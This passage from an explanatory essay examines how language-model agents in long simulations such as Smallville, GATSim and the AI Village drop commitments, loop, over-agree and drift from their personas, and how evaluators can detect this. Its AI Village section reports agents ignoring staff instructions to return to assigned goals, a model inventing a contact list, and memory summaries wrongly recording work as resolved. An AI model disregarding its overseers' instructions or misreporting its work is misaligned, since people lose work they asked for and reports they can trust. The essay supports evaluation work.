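# Dropped plans, repetitive loops and role drift in long simulations with language-model agents

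## How a generative agent carries a plan from one day to the next

A generative agent is a simulated character whose actions a language model writes, based on a description of the character, a store of memories and the current scene. Since 2023 researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated towns and run them for days or weeks of simulated time. A simulated day may take minutes or a full day of real time. Joon Sung Park, the Stanford graduate student behind the best-known of these towns, described two uses for the agents in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023): game characters who remember the player, and trial communities in which a designer could test a moderation rule before applying it to real people. Both uses require an agent's character and appointments to carry over from one day to the next. But agents often miss meetings they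 agreed to, repeat actions that no longer have a point, agree with nearly everyone, or drift from the character that the researchers wrote for them.

Finding the cause of such a failure requires some knowledge of how a plan survives the night in the first place.

### What can last between two calls

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it carries nothing over from one call to the next. A model that has just written "I will come on Friday at five" has no record of the sentence when the next request arrives. Information can last in only three places: the model's weights, which are set in training; the fixed part of the prompt, which goes into every call; and text outside the model, which a program stores and pastes into a later prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) makes almost the same distinction between parametric, contextual and external memory,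 but its contextual memory covers everything in the current prompt. It also corrects a common misunderstanding of "stateless", which means only that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A product built around a stateless model can still retain a great deal of information.

The program that does the remembering is the harness. It stores the agent's memories, decides when the model runs and carries out the actions that the model writes. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives the arrangement as a formula, here without its time indices:

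y ~ f_θ( φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

At each step, a generative agent turns its current observation and state into prompt text and adds the entries from its memory store that suit a query. The language model, whose weights stay fixed, produces the output from this prompt. Memories in the store can affect that output only if the agent retrieves them, so a promise that is stored but not retrieved has no influence on that step.

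The agent's aims persist from one day to the next because the harness stores text about them and shows it to the model again. This is memory-based persistence. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a model without such a store has to keep its past and its unfinished work in a prompt that soon disappears.

Some of an agent's behavior doesn't depend on the store, though. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests and answer helpfully and politely, and Lin stresses that it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A user can't simply remove it. The polite manner is therefore present in every call, whatever character the agent is playing, but the promise for Friday is present only if the harness fetches it.

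### One step in Smallville

Most later work copies or argues with the design of Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents with a café, a bar, a college and a few shops. Park, Morris and colleagues described it in *Generative Agents* (2023), first posted in April of that year, and ran it on gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. That model is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The architecture has held up better, as its designers predicted. They also cautioned in a footnote against taking their verbs literally, comparing the agents to animated Disney characters, who seem alive but have no agency of their own. The same caution applies to verbs such as "remembers" and "decides" below.

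Each agent begins as a persona, a written description of who the agent is, what it values and what it does. The persona is one paragraph of English that gives an occupation, some traits and a list of relationships. In Smallville, the harness splits this paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory alongside the agent's other memories.

At each tick of the town's clock, the harness notifies the agent of every person and object within a set visual range and writes these observations to the agent's memory stream, a time-stamped list of plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". It retrieves a few older memories relevant to what the agent has just seen. It then prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react or keep to its plan, giving it a short summary of the agent, the time, the agent's current activity, the new observation and the retrieved memories. Usually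 the agent keeps to its plan, as when a painter notices her own easel. But when John Lin comes home early and sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the model's output is that he should ask Eddy about the music Eddy is composing. The model writes the agent's action as a sentence, and the harness turns it into movement across the map and changes in objects, such as a coffee machine going from "off" to "brewing coffee". The action then goes into the memory stream as a new observation.

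Everything hangs on which memories the harness retrieves. It ranks the whole stream by a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Park and colleagues include a weight for each of the three terms but set all the weights to 1. Before adding the terms, the harness rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 across the stream by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. It then puts as many of the top-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit.

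A memory's recency score decays exponentially with each game hour since the harness last retrieved it, not since its creation; each entry stores both timestamps. One edition of the paper gives a decay factor of 0.99, and the August 2023 revision gives 0.995. A promise that is retrieved often therefore keeps a high recency score, while an equally old one that no situation calls for loses it. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, a later reimplementation, instead computes recency from an entry's age in simulation steps and currently leaves out relevance, so a claim about the Smallville architecture may not hold for a simulation that only cites it.

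Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns once, when the memory enters the stream. The prompt calls this "poignancy" and gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model rates cleaning a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the query. The harness converts both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

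A trivial new memory can outrank an old promise. In a made-up example, the promise has an importance of 5 in a stream whose scores run from 1 to 10, which rescales to 0.44. Its rescaled relevance to the present query is 0.8. It has gone longer without retrieval than any other entry, so its recency is 0 whatever the decay rate, and its total score is 1.24. A note from seconds ago that the kettle is on has a recency of 1, an importance of 2 (rescaled to 0.11) and a relevance of 0.3. It scores 1.41, so it goes in first. Enough such notes over a morning can push the promise off the end of the list.

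### Reflections and day plans

Raw observations are a poor guide to what matters to a character, so the harness periodically has the model write conclusions from them. It adds up the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes a threshold (150 in the August 2023 revision). Smallville's agents reflected two or three times a day. The model first receives the 100 most recent records and names the three most salient questions they could answer, such as what Klaus Mueller is passionate about. The harness retrieves memories for each question, and the model then writes five insights, such as "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", each with the numbers of the records that support it. The harness stores these insights in the stream, where later retrievals can find them and later reflections can build on them. Reflection mostly produces statements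 about character and relationships, not appointments. An appointment also drops out of the 100 most recent records quickly, because two or three reflections a day imply 100 to 150 events a day if an average event scores 3.

Each morning the harness prompts the model for a rough plan of the agent's day, and the model returns five to eight items, such as classes from ten o'clock and work on a composition from one to five. Every item has a place, a starting time and a duration. The harness stores the plan in the memory stream and has the model break it down first into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. The model fills in the fine detail only for the near future because plans are likely to change. In the morning prompt that Park and colleagues print, the only material from the past is the summary of the agent and a summary of the previous day.

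### One promise, from Monday to Friday

Suppose that on Monday afternoon Ana invites Ben to her café, and Ben answers, "I will come on Friday at five." He now has a commitment, which is something an agent has said or recorded that it will do later. Many things could prevent him from keeping it.

The plan has to enter the memory stream in a usable form. The Smallville stream did contain dialogue, since the researchers later searched it for the conversations in which agents had heard about a party. But one of the paper's sample observations records only that Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café, and her friend Maria Lopez are discussing plans for a party there. A similar record for Ben and Ana would not include the day or hour.

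The model then scores the memory for poignancy. Coffee with an acquaintance is not poignant, and the scale does not measure obligation. The score also does not rise as Friday approaches.

Carrying Ben's Monday promise through to Friday is harder. Tuesday's planning prompt includes a summary of Monday, so the promise has a fair chance of appearing there, three days before he needs it. Friday's prompt includes a summary of Thursday. Unless Ben happened to talk about the café on Thursday, the promise can reach Friday's plan only through the general summary of who he is. The harness builds that summary from three queries about his core characteristics, his current daily occupation and his feeling about his recent progress in life, and none of them is about his promises. This looks like the weakest point of the design for any commitment more than a day ahead.

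If the promise is left out of the day's plan, Ben has one more chance to remember it, when the harness retrieves memories in reaction to what he sees. Those queries concern the person in view and what that person is doing. If Ana walks past at noon, the harness will look up Ben's relationship with her and may well find the invitation, but if she stays behind her counter, nothing triggers that search. The prompt includes the time of day as a line of text, but in this architecture only a plan entry with a starting time can trigger an action at a set hour.

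Retrieval can also return only half of what Ben needs. When Tom Moreno, a Smallville agent, was asked about Isabella's party, he was not sure there was one but remembered that he had to discuss the mayoral election with her there. The harness had retrieved the memory of what they planned to discuss but not the memory of the party itself. A memory that reaches the prompt may still go unused. According to *Agent Memory* (2026), models routinely lose facts in the middle of a long prompt, so a larger context window would reduce the competition with memories of the kettle but would not fully solve the problem.

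Suppose all goes well and Friday's plan includes "five o'clock, Ana's café". At ten to five a neighbour stops Ben in the street. If the model decides that he should react, the harness regenerates his plan from that moment on, and he will get to the café only if the new plan includes it again. Park and colleagues mention a possible improvement, which is to replace only the parts of a plan that need to change, but the Smallville harness did not do this. Meanwhile, the conversation continues until one of the two agents decides to end it, which a model that tends to be polite is slow to do.

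The last obstacle is choosing where the action happens. The model picks a location for each action from the areas the agent knows, and is instructed to keep the agent in its current area if the activity is possible there. An entry that reads "have coffee with Ana" only implies a place, so if Ben is at home, the model may keep him there because he has a kitchen.

In newer designs, whether a plan survives depends less on how the harness ranks memories and more on whether the model records the plan and looks it up. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with a diary, a to-do list, a calendar and a separate record of each relationship. The role description is in the system prompt, the fixed text at the head of every call, where later memories cannot crowd it out. A calendar entry needs no poignancy score, but the model must choose to write it and to check the calendar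 on Friday. The agent also searches past events through explicit retrieval calls.

### Four failures

A dropped plan is a commitment or plan that the agent neither carries out nor knowingly cancels. For example, Ben has dropped his plan if he is at home on Friday evening and hasn't messaged Ana. An example from Smallville is slightly less clear. Five of the twelve agents invited to Isabella's party came. When the researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, four expressed interest in attending but had made no plan to go. The paper doesn't make clear whether these four had ever accepted the invitation, and if they hadn't, they strictly had nothing to drop.

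A loop is a run of near-identical actions or utterances that no longer changes the world or serves the agent's stated purpose. For example, if the model gets the background of Klaus Mueller, a simulated student, and the time but no plan, he eats lunch at twelve, again at half past twelve and again at one. Each lunch is sensible for a student around midday, so the fault is visible only in the sequence. Park and colleagues include planning in the agent's architecture to prevent this.

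Excessive politeness and agreement may be the most deeply rooted failure, since the agents' designers suspect that instruction tuning causes it. Mei Lin greets her husband formally, asks about his day and ends with "It was good talking to you as always." Isabella receives proposals for her party that have little to do with her, such as a Shakespearean reading session and a professional networking event, and rarely says no. These habits also disrupt plans, because an agent that cannot refuse takes on commitments it has no time for, and one that cannot end a conversation is late for the commitments it already has.

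Role drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour or self-description away from its persona that its experiences in the simulation do not justify. Isabella is a possible example. Her persona gave her no interest in English literature, but after two days of other people's suggestions she said, when asked whether she liked it, that she was "very interested in literature". A single interview answer cannot show that the change was lasting, and she may have picked up the interest from people around her who talked about Shakespeare, as people do from their friends. However, she hardly ever turned down a suggestion, which is evidence against a natural change of taste.

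### What two days can hide

Smallville's evaluation covered two full game days. Akkil and colleagues list its horizon as one to seven simulated days, but the published results come from the two-day run. One reason to stop there was that the run cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days to compute. Park and colleagues call the timescale short and ask for longer observation.

A two-day run contains only one complete night. Isabella's party was on the 14th of February. She decorated the café on the afternoon of the 13th, and Maria invited Klaus that evening. For a guest who heard about the party on the 13th, the summary of that day put the invitation directly into the next morning's planning prompt. The architecture's most famous success therefore required agents to carry a plan through only one night, which is about the easiest case. As an invented example, suppose that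 an agent retains a promise through each night with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other nights. On average, it would still have 90 per cent of its promises after one night, 66 per cent after four and 25 per cent after thirteen. Real nights are surely not independent, but it would be hard to tell such an agent from a perfectly reliable one in a two-day run.

Repetitive loops and role drift take time to appear for other reasons. An agent that has the same conversation on two mornings has a routine, but by the twelfth morning it begins to look like a loop. Drift develops as the memory stream fills up. On the first day, the phrases of the persona make up a good part of what the harness can retrieve. By the second week, they compete for retrieval with many hundreds of other entries, including every enthusiasm the agent has expressed to its neighbours out of politeness. The harness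 regularly rebuilds the agent's summary from retrieved memories and puts it into most prompts, so these enthusiasms can end up in the description of who the agent is. Park and colleagues expected the summary to change as records accumulate and regarded this as part of the design, though the same mechanism produces both growth and drift.

Evidence from longer runs is still thin, and little of it concerns appointments. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI used their own platform to run five worlds of ten agents each for fifteen days, with different underlying models. The worlds diverged within the first week. In the world that mixed four models, crimes such as theft and arson rose quickly and then levelled off, so a forecast made during the rise would have been wrong about the second week. They present one representative run for each world and say that repeated runs were qualitatively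 similar.

Regmi and Pudasaini (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, went further, with 100 agents and up to 26 simulated weeks. The distribution of wealth seemed almost fixed over two weeks, with a correlation of 0.964, where 1 would mean no change. The correlation fell to 0.832 at 12 weeks and 0.752 at 26 weeks. Changes in wealth don't show whether agents kept their promises, and deleting the agents' memories made no detectable difference to any measured outcome, so stored text may have had little to do with this slow shift. Still, two weeks was too short to reveal the shift in their town.

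## Recognising dropped plans and forgotten commitments

A dropped plan is hard to spot in a log because it is something that did not happen. If Ben had plans for Friday but stays at home, the log describes a believable, ordinary evening. To notice the missed plan, a reader needs a separate list of what the agents said they would do.

### Making the list

The evaluator reads the dialogues, stored plans and reflections and lists each commitment in a table, noting who made it, with whom, what they agreed to do, when and where, and the line of the log where it appears. The evaluator should set rules for unclear cases before anyone looks at the outcomes. An unanswered invitation isn't a commitment yet and belongs on a separate list. The rules should also state whether "I'd love to, if I can" counts as a commitment and the last day that "some time this week" covers. An evaluator who settles such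 cases after seeing who turned up will be tempted to read the absentees' vague replies as refusals.

A joint agreement gets one row that names every agent involved, because agents can each follow their own plans exactly and still fail to do what they agreed to do together.

For each row, the evaluator looks up where the agent was at the agreed time, who else was there and what they were doing. The evaluator should also check whether that day's plan mentions the appointment, because an agent that drinks coffee in Ana's café every day at five would be there on Friday even if it had forgotten its promise to come.

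The misses then fall into five groups, according to where the commitment got lost between the conversation and the action:

| Kind of miss | What the evaluator finds | Ben's promise to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored | No memory holds the commitment in a usable form | The stream has "Ben and Ana are talking", without a day or hour |
| Stored but not retrieved | A memory holds it, but no prompt contains that memory in time | The promise stays in the stream all Friday |
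| Retrieved but not scheduled | A prompt contains it, but the resulting plan does not | The promise is in Ben's prompt at noon, and he carries on painting his fence |
| Scheduled but displaced | A plan contained it, and something later pushed it out | A neighbour stops Ben at ten to five, and his new plan has no café in it |
| Knowingly cancelled | The agent's own text mentions the commitment and gives it up | Ben messages Ana that he has a cold |

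The evaluator works down the table and stops at the first break. A commitment that the agent knowingly cancelled is not a dropped plan, but whether the agent told its partner is also worth recording, because the partner may still be waiting for it.

This sorting needs a record of which memories went into each prompt. Without one, an evaluator can't tell whether the harness never retrieved a promise or the model received it but didn't act on it. In a Smallville-style stream, saving the prompts during the run is much easier than reconstructing the record afterwards, because each memory keeps only the time of its latest retrieval. Interviewing the agent after the run can overwrite even that. For example, asking about the party retrieves the invitation and updates its timestamp, unless the interviewer uses a copy of the agent.

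### Who forgot the Valentine's party?

The party in Smallville makes a good exercise because Park and colleagues followed up on the guests who stayed away. By the end of the second day, twelve agents besides Isabella knew about the party. The researchers asked all 25 agents whether there was a party, and for every "yes" they found the conversation in the agent's memory stream where it had heard the news. This rules out "never stored" as the explanation for the seven absentees, at least for the party's existence.

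The four agents who were interested in the party but had made no plan to go seem to have forgotten their invitations. We can't tell from the interview whether the harness failed to retrieve the invitation on the day or the model saw it and planned something else. The interviewer's question also mentions the party, so an agent can pass this test by recalling an invitation that nothing would have prompted it to remember on an ordinary afternoon.

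The other three absentees named a conflict. Rajiv Patel, a painter, answered that he was focusing on his upcoming show and "I don't really have time to make any plans for Valentine's Day." He may have forgotten the party rather than decided to skip it, because the model writes such an answer only when the question is asked, and a painter could naturally say he was busy with a show whether or not the party had figured in his plans. To find out, the evaluator would have to look for the party in the prompts and plans of the 14th. If it isn't there, Rajiv belongs with the four who forgot.

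Five of the twelve guests attended the party, but that rate is little evidence of forgetting unless each guest's reply is checked. It isn't clear whether any of the seven absentees had accepted, so the number of dropped plans could be anywhere from zero to seven. It would be seven only if all of them had accepted and the three excuses were thought of only afterwards. The clearest commitment in the paper's account is that of Klaus, who accepted Maria's invitation on the evening of the 13th and was at the party at five the next day.

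Tom's case is easier to classify. His memory stream held the news of the party, but the harness fetched only what he was to discuss there, so the party falls under "stored but not retrieved". His answer shows why the list should have separate columns for the time, place and purpose of a commitment. Tom remembered the purpose, but he couldn't act on it without knowing whether to go. Park and colleagues also cite Rajiv, who said that he hadn't been following the election too closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy. This is weaker evidence, since someone who had heard of one candidate and taken no further interest could truthfully say the same.

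Interviews can also add commitments that nobody made. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor, and when asked about it she added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", which the two had never discussed. An evaluator who believed her would record that Sam missed an announcement. Every row should therefore cite a log line from before the interview. Outright inventions seem to have been rare in Smallville, where the researchers found six hallucinations among 453 answers that agents gave about which other agents they knew.

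An agent can remember a commitment and still go to the wrong place. As Smallville's agents learned about more locations, some chose less typical ones. Many had lunch at the café at first, but some switched to a nearby bar after they found out about it, although the designers had meant the bar for evenings. This is harmless for an agent eating alone, but if two agents agree to "have lunch" without naming a place, one may wait at the café while the other is at the bar, even though both plans include the appointment. Some agents also walked into shops that had closed at five. An evaluator who reads only the agents' descriptions of their actions could count an errand as done when the agent could not have completed it.

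### Why yesterday's invitation loses

An agent can have an invitation in memory for a day without it ever appearing in a prompt, even when the agent observes something relevant. The following example uses Smallville's retrieval rule with invented numbers.

Nora, a painter, accepts an invitation on Monday at eleven to a party on Tuesday at five. When the party starts, she is in her studio, working on a show. Her neighbour Leo, who has been helping her with the show, walks past on his way to the party. The harness searches her memory for entries about Leo and what he is doing, and the prompt has room for three. The harness hasn't retrieved any of the entries since storing them, and the oldest entry in her memory is 40 hours old. Importance scores in her memory run from 1 to 6, and the invitation scores 4.

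With a decay factor of 0.995 per hour, the invitation's recency is 0.995³⁰, or 0.86. A note stored this minute has a recency of 1, and the 40-hour-old entry has 0.82. So far the difference between a day-old invitation and a fresh note is only 0.14. But then the harness rescales recency so that the stalest entry gets 0 and the freshest gets 1:

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.23

The table gives the rescaled values from unrounded figures.

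| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency before rescaling | Recency after rescaling | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora and Leo choose a frame | 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Nora mixes a blue for the show | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.70 |
| Nora worries about the last canvas | 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.69 |
| Nora accepts the invitation | 30 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.63 |

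The invitation scores higher on importance and relevance than any of the notes about the show, but it ranks last and is left out of the prompt. If the harness had not rescaled the recency scores before adding them, the invitation would have ranked first with 2.26, ahead of the frame with 1.89. Rescaling widened the recency gap between them from 0.14 to 0.77.

Changing the decay factor would not have helped much. With 0.99 in place of 0.995, the invitation's rescaled recency is 0.21, because rescaling cancels out most of the difference between the two rates over such a short period. The age of the oldest entry matters far more. In a two-day run no entry can go more than 48 hours without retrieval, so recency before rescaling never falls below 0.79, and the harness stretches the small range between 0.79 and 1 over the full scale. If one entry in Nora's stream had gone 300 hours without retrieval,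 the invitation's rescaled recency would be 0.82, and it would be first on the list. This rule therefore lowers the ranking of yesterday's appointments most early in a run, while later the main problem is the number of other entries competing with them.

The result is also fragile, since the invitation would have scored 1.83 and ranked second if the model had rated its importance at 5. An evaluator who has saved the stream can repeat this calculation for every missed appointment to see whether the memory fell just below the cut-off or far below it.

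### Agreements that several agents share

The list needs joint rows because of cases like those in *GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025), a traffic simulation with 70 agents in 43 households. Before an agent settles its plan for the day, it can talk to family members and friends, and the harness adds a summary of the conversation to both parties' memories. The agents can then revise their plans while they wait at a junction or a stop, at intervals during an activity, and when an activity ends.

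Childcare was the main test of coordination, and it often went wrong. Sometimes the parents' conversation left it unclear who would do a task, so both took it on or each left it to the other. In one example, the father plans to drive to the school at 16:45 to collect Emily, and the mother plans to leave the hospital at 15:10 to do the same. An evaluator who checks each parent only against his or her own plan will find nothing wrong if both arrive. A single row reading "one parent collects Emily" shows that both have planned the same pickup. The mother's plan also contradicts itself, because it has her on clinical duty until 17:00.

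In other cases the parents did agree, but one of them then changed plans during the day without renegotiating, even though the revision procedure lets agents talk to each other before they decide. These cases belong under "scheduled but displaced". Liu and colleagues say that meetings between friends and shared rides also require coordination, but they don't report results for them, so the evidence for broken agreements comes mostly from parents.

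Another of their logs shows how such a revision might look to a partner. Michael Chen, a museum curator, is due to meet Gloria Campbell at an office in town. He stops at a supermarket for ten minutes and spends 80 minutes in a queue. At 14:05 the model reasons that he can still make his 13:15 departure if he leaves now. The new plan has him at the office by 14:20, and the printed revision contains no message to Gloria. The harness kept the appointment in his plan throughout, so this failure can be found only by comparing the plan with the agreed time, not by searching for missing entries.

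GATSim also deletes old memories, which adds a way to lose an appointment that Smallville didn't have. A conversation lasts between 4 and 48 hours in memory, depending on its importance:

lifespan = 4 + 44 × importance^3.2

If importance runs from 0 to 1, a conversation of middling importance (0.5) expires after just under nine hours. Ben's promise to Ana on Monday could last until Wednesday at most, unless the harness retrieved it before then or the model copied it into a reflection. Retrieval extends a memory's life, and a reflection can last eight days. An evaluator who searches the final memory store for the promise would wrongly conclude that the harness never stored it, so the search has to cover the store as it was on Monday evening.

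Agents can carry errands from one day to the next through their reflections when they are prompted to include unfinished business. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent plans to go to the supermarket on Tuesday at half past five but skips it because of a traffic jam. Its reflection that evening includes a note to reschedule, the next morning's long-term reflection repeats the note, and Wednesday's plan includes the supermarket at half past five. The trip was postponed with a written reason and a new date, so it doesn't count as a dropped plan. Smallville's reflections mostly concern character and relationships, so they would have been less likely to preserve the errand.

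GATSim requires every agent to be home by the end of the day and checks this commitment automatically. If an agent isn't home, the harness teleports it there and prompts the model to reflect on why the journey failed. GATSim has no similar check for agreements between parents, although a program could compare the two parents' plans for the same child.

Liu and colleagues found that the larger of two of Alibaba's Qwen models coordinated significantly better than the smaller one, and they recommend using a stronger model as the most direct remedy. They give no failure rates for either model, so it is hard to say how much of the problem this would remove.

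### Dropped goals in the AI Village

The AI Village shows how newer models behave over much longer periods, though its agents work on real computers rather than in a simulated town with a map and clock. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in April 2025 with four agents. Each agent has a Linux computer, an email account and internet access, and they share a group chat. The staff set a goal, such as raising money for charity, and mostly let the agents work on their own. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, according to an outside observer's account, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026).

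The AI Village handles memory differently from Smallville, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. Every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write down what it wants to keep and adds the new text to the agent's memory file. The whole file goes into the prompt for the next session. If the file gets too long, the agent must rewrite it in a shorter form. There is no scoring rule like Smallville's, which can rank a trivial note above a promise, so a promise can only go missing if the agent leaves it out of the file or cuts it later.

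Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes stops recording in its memory that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. When an agent rewrites its memory, it can also keep a note but change its meaning. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, traced the origin of a strange rule in the memory of Gemini 3.1, a Google model. The rule listed discussion threads to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Gemini had originally marked those threads to avoid pointless posting, because agents were talking to themselves in circles there.

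Compressing memories can also hide unfinished work. Kozobarich gives examples of memories, such as "That issue has been resolved", that lost their original uncertainty after a few summaries. An agent that later reads such a memory has no reason to check whether the work was finished. The evaluator should therefore take the outcome of each item on the commitment list from the relevant document or website, not from the agent's record of having finished it.

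Much of what the agents write never goes into the memory file. They keep handoff notes, onboarding guides and collections of lessons in shared documents and code repositories. Kozobarich found that they rarely go back to these and that they later rediscover the same lessons. Such cases fall under "stored but not retrieved", and they lead to duplicated work more than to missed appointments. Agents can also use a search tool to ask about the Village's past, but only if something prompts them to.

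A clear case of "retrieved but not scheduled" came up in May 2026, when the staff asked the agents to spend a day improving their own memories. Claude Opus 4.7 had sent a colleague the same feedback twice, although its memory contained a rule to look through recent events for its own messages first. The rule was in the prompt, but no step of the agent's routine called for it. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) quotes the model's explanation that "rules in memory don't run themselves". A model's account of its own mistake is not strong evidence about what went on inside it, but this one fits the memory file and the duplicate message, which are both on record.

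Agents have also dropped whole goals for other work. AI Digest's goal summaries, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which carry a warning about possible errors, describe two cases. During a week of debates in September 2025, the agents forfeited speeches and then abandoned debating to document supposed software bugs, though a staff member repeatedly told them to return to the debates. They couldn't reproduce 48 per cent of the bugs. The previous month, OpenAI's o3 spent a week meant for computer games scrolling through its browser history in search of a spreadsheet. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes o3 and GPT-5 as notorious for neglecting their goals for weeks on end to work on spreadsheets. Forgetting is probably not the main cause. The debaters had a person reminding them, and by June 2026 the harness repeated the current goal in every agent's system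 prompt, though it may not have done so from the start.

Some missed tasks are harder to classify. In September 2025 the agents designed an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They had collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed when they discovered that they had never implemented the conditions the experiment was supposed to compare. It is unclear from the published summary whether this step dropped out of their notes or stayed on a to-do list while they did other work. The transcripts might show which happened. In another case from 2025, o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts while organising an event. The other agents accepted it, and the search for it took more than eight hours. Any task that depended on the list was impossible from the beginning because the list had never existed.

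Agents seem to keep to goals better when the goals have a clear end point. In November 2025 the agents had to start a blog on Substack and "join the blogosphere". *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a day in the Village, lists ten agents' blogs and calls that half of the goal a success, but reports that the agents joined the blogosphere only intermittently. An agent can finish opening a blog, whereas joining the blogosphere means reading and replying week after week, and an evaluator would have to decide in advance how much of that is enough.

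Newer models appear to drop fewer goals. Tekofsky writes that o3 regularly abandoned its assignments for spreadsheets and that GPT-5.2 has not done so. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave up, whereas Gemini 3 Pro persists through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches in a tournament where the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 played 8, although match counts measure pace rather than whether a model sticks to a plan.

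The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Tekofsky points out. Each model has a single instance with a single memory, so one bad note can shape months of behaviour. The agents also influence each other, as the contact list showed. GPT-5.2 arrived only in the last weeks of the nine months under review, while o3 had been there since April, so GPT-5.2 had much less time in which it could neglect a goal for weeks. I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

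The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.4 neither falls asleep in the Village, as GPT-4o did, nor loops, as GPT-4.1 did. However, it avoided its goal in a new way, by monitoring the Village through repeated searches of its history. In February 2026, the staff urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" (AI Digest, 2026). Three months later, on the day of the memory goal, Gemini 3.5 Flash still needed four automated nudges for idling. An idle agent hasn't necessarily forgotten anything, so these cases belong under "retrieved but not scheduled" if the goal was in the prompt.

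The amounts the agents raised for charity do not help in comparing the generations of models. They collected about $2,000 in 2025 and $510 in 2026, but Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, which had supplied most of the donations. A count of kept and missed commitments would be a better measure. AI Digest has released more than a year of the Village's transcripts to researchers, who could count the commitments for each goal and compare the models.

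## Detecting repeated actions and conversations

A loop leaves more evidence in the log than a dropped plan, but agents that are working properly also repeat themselves. A café owner opens her café every morning, and a student goes to the library on most days. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make Smallville cheaper to run and noticed that its agents often make the same trivial decisions, such as brushing their teeth. Their harness saves money by reusing the model's earlier answer when a similar plan comes up. This works only because much of an agent's day resembles the day before, so an evaluator who flagged every repeated line would flag a lot of normal behavior.

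### Telling a routine from a loop

Park and colleagues explain why agents need plans with the example of Klaus, who eats lunch three times between twelve and one when he has no plan. With a plan, he eats one lunch at the café while reading, works on his research paper at the library from one, and walks in the park at three. This example is an illustration, not an event from a logged run, so we can't use it to estimate how common such loops are.

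An evaluator can't tell from the wording of a log alone whether an agent is in a loop. The log might contain "Klaus is eating lunch" at noon, at 12:30 and at noon the next day. The first and third lunches serve a purpose, but the second does nothing for Klaus or anyone else in the town because he has already eaten. The evaluator has to apply both parts of the definition of a loop and ask whether the repetition still changes the world and whether it still serves the agent's stated purpose.

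In a log from GATSim, the traffic simulation, Isabella Rodriguez, who shares a name with Smallville's café worker, had agreed with Sophia Nguyen to see a film at three o'clock and to leave the coffee shop by half past two. Liu and colleagues had instructed the model to avoid repetitive conversations, and the prompt for Isabella's next chat request included a summary of this one. The model still wrote to Sophia again, suggesting the three o'clock show "as planned" and giving the same departure time.

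One such message could pass for a reminder between friends, but it gave Sophia no reason to do anything differently. The only new detail was the film's title, which the summary of the first conversation had left out. Liu and colleagues report that the agent kept returning to the subject, and each repetition is harder to explain as a reminder.

The two cases look alike in a log but have different causes. Klaus's prompt had no record of his earlier lunches, so a better memory might have stopped him. Isabella's prompt included a record of the earlier conversation, and the words "as planned" suggest that the model used it. The evaluator needs the saved prompts to tell such cases apart, as with dropped plans.

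Some repeated actions change the world but achieve very little. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested task agents, rather than characters in a simulated town, on puzzles in which they had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one puzzle, the agent breeds an invented species to work out how it inherits its traits. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3 crossed a blue organism with a white one, wrote a note, looked up the offspring, and then crossed a blue and a white one from the new generation. It repeated this cycle many times. In four consecutive notes, it drew the same conclusion about colour and listed the same next step, which was to investigate why some offspring don't survive, but it didn't do so in the calls that followed.

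Each cross added ten organisms to the laboratory, so the world was changing. The agent may even have learned something, because its notes mention that all the offspring had ridged shells from the third of these crosses onward. However, its purpose was to find the rules of inheritance, and its view of colour didn't change. Luo and colleagues classify the run as repetitive looping. They drew up their error categories by reading the agents' records themselves, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro apply them. Most readers would probably agree with the classification, but they might disagree about when the loop began.

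The case suggests narrowing the first question to whether the change matters for anything an agent in the simulation is trying to do. The second question needs care in a town because personas often state very broad purposes. GATSim's Isabella "loves making people feel welcome", and almost any conversation serves that purpose. The evaluator should therefore use the purpose of the particular plan or conversation, in this case agreeing on a film and a time. By this test, two agents who keep thanking each other and saying goodbye are also in a loop, although politeness is the more likely cause.

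### Measuring similarity and entropy

A fifteen-day run produces too many lines to read closely, so the evaluator needs a way to find suspicious stretches. One way is to measure how similar each utterance is to the previous few, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings. Smallville uses the same measure to score relevance.

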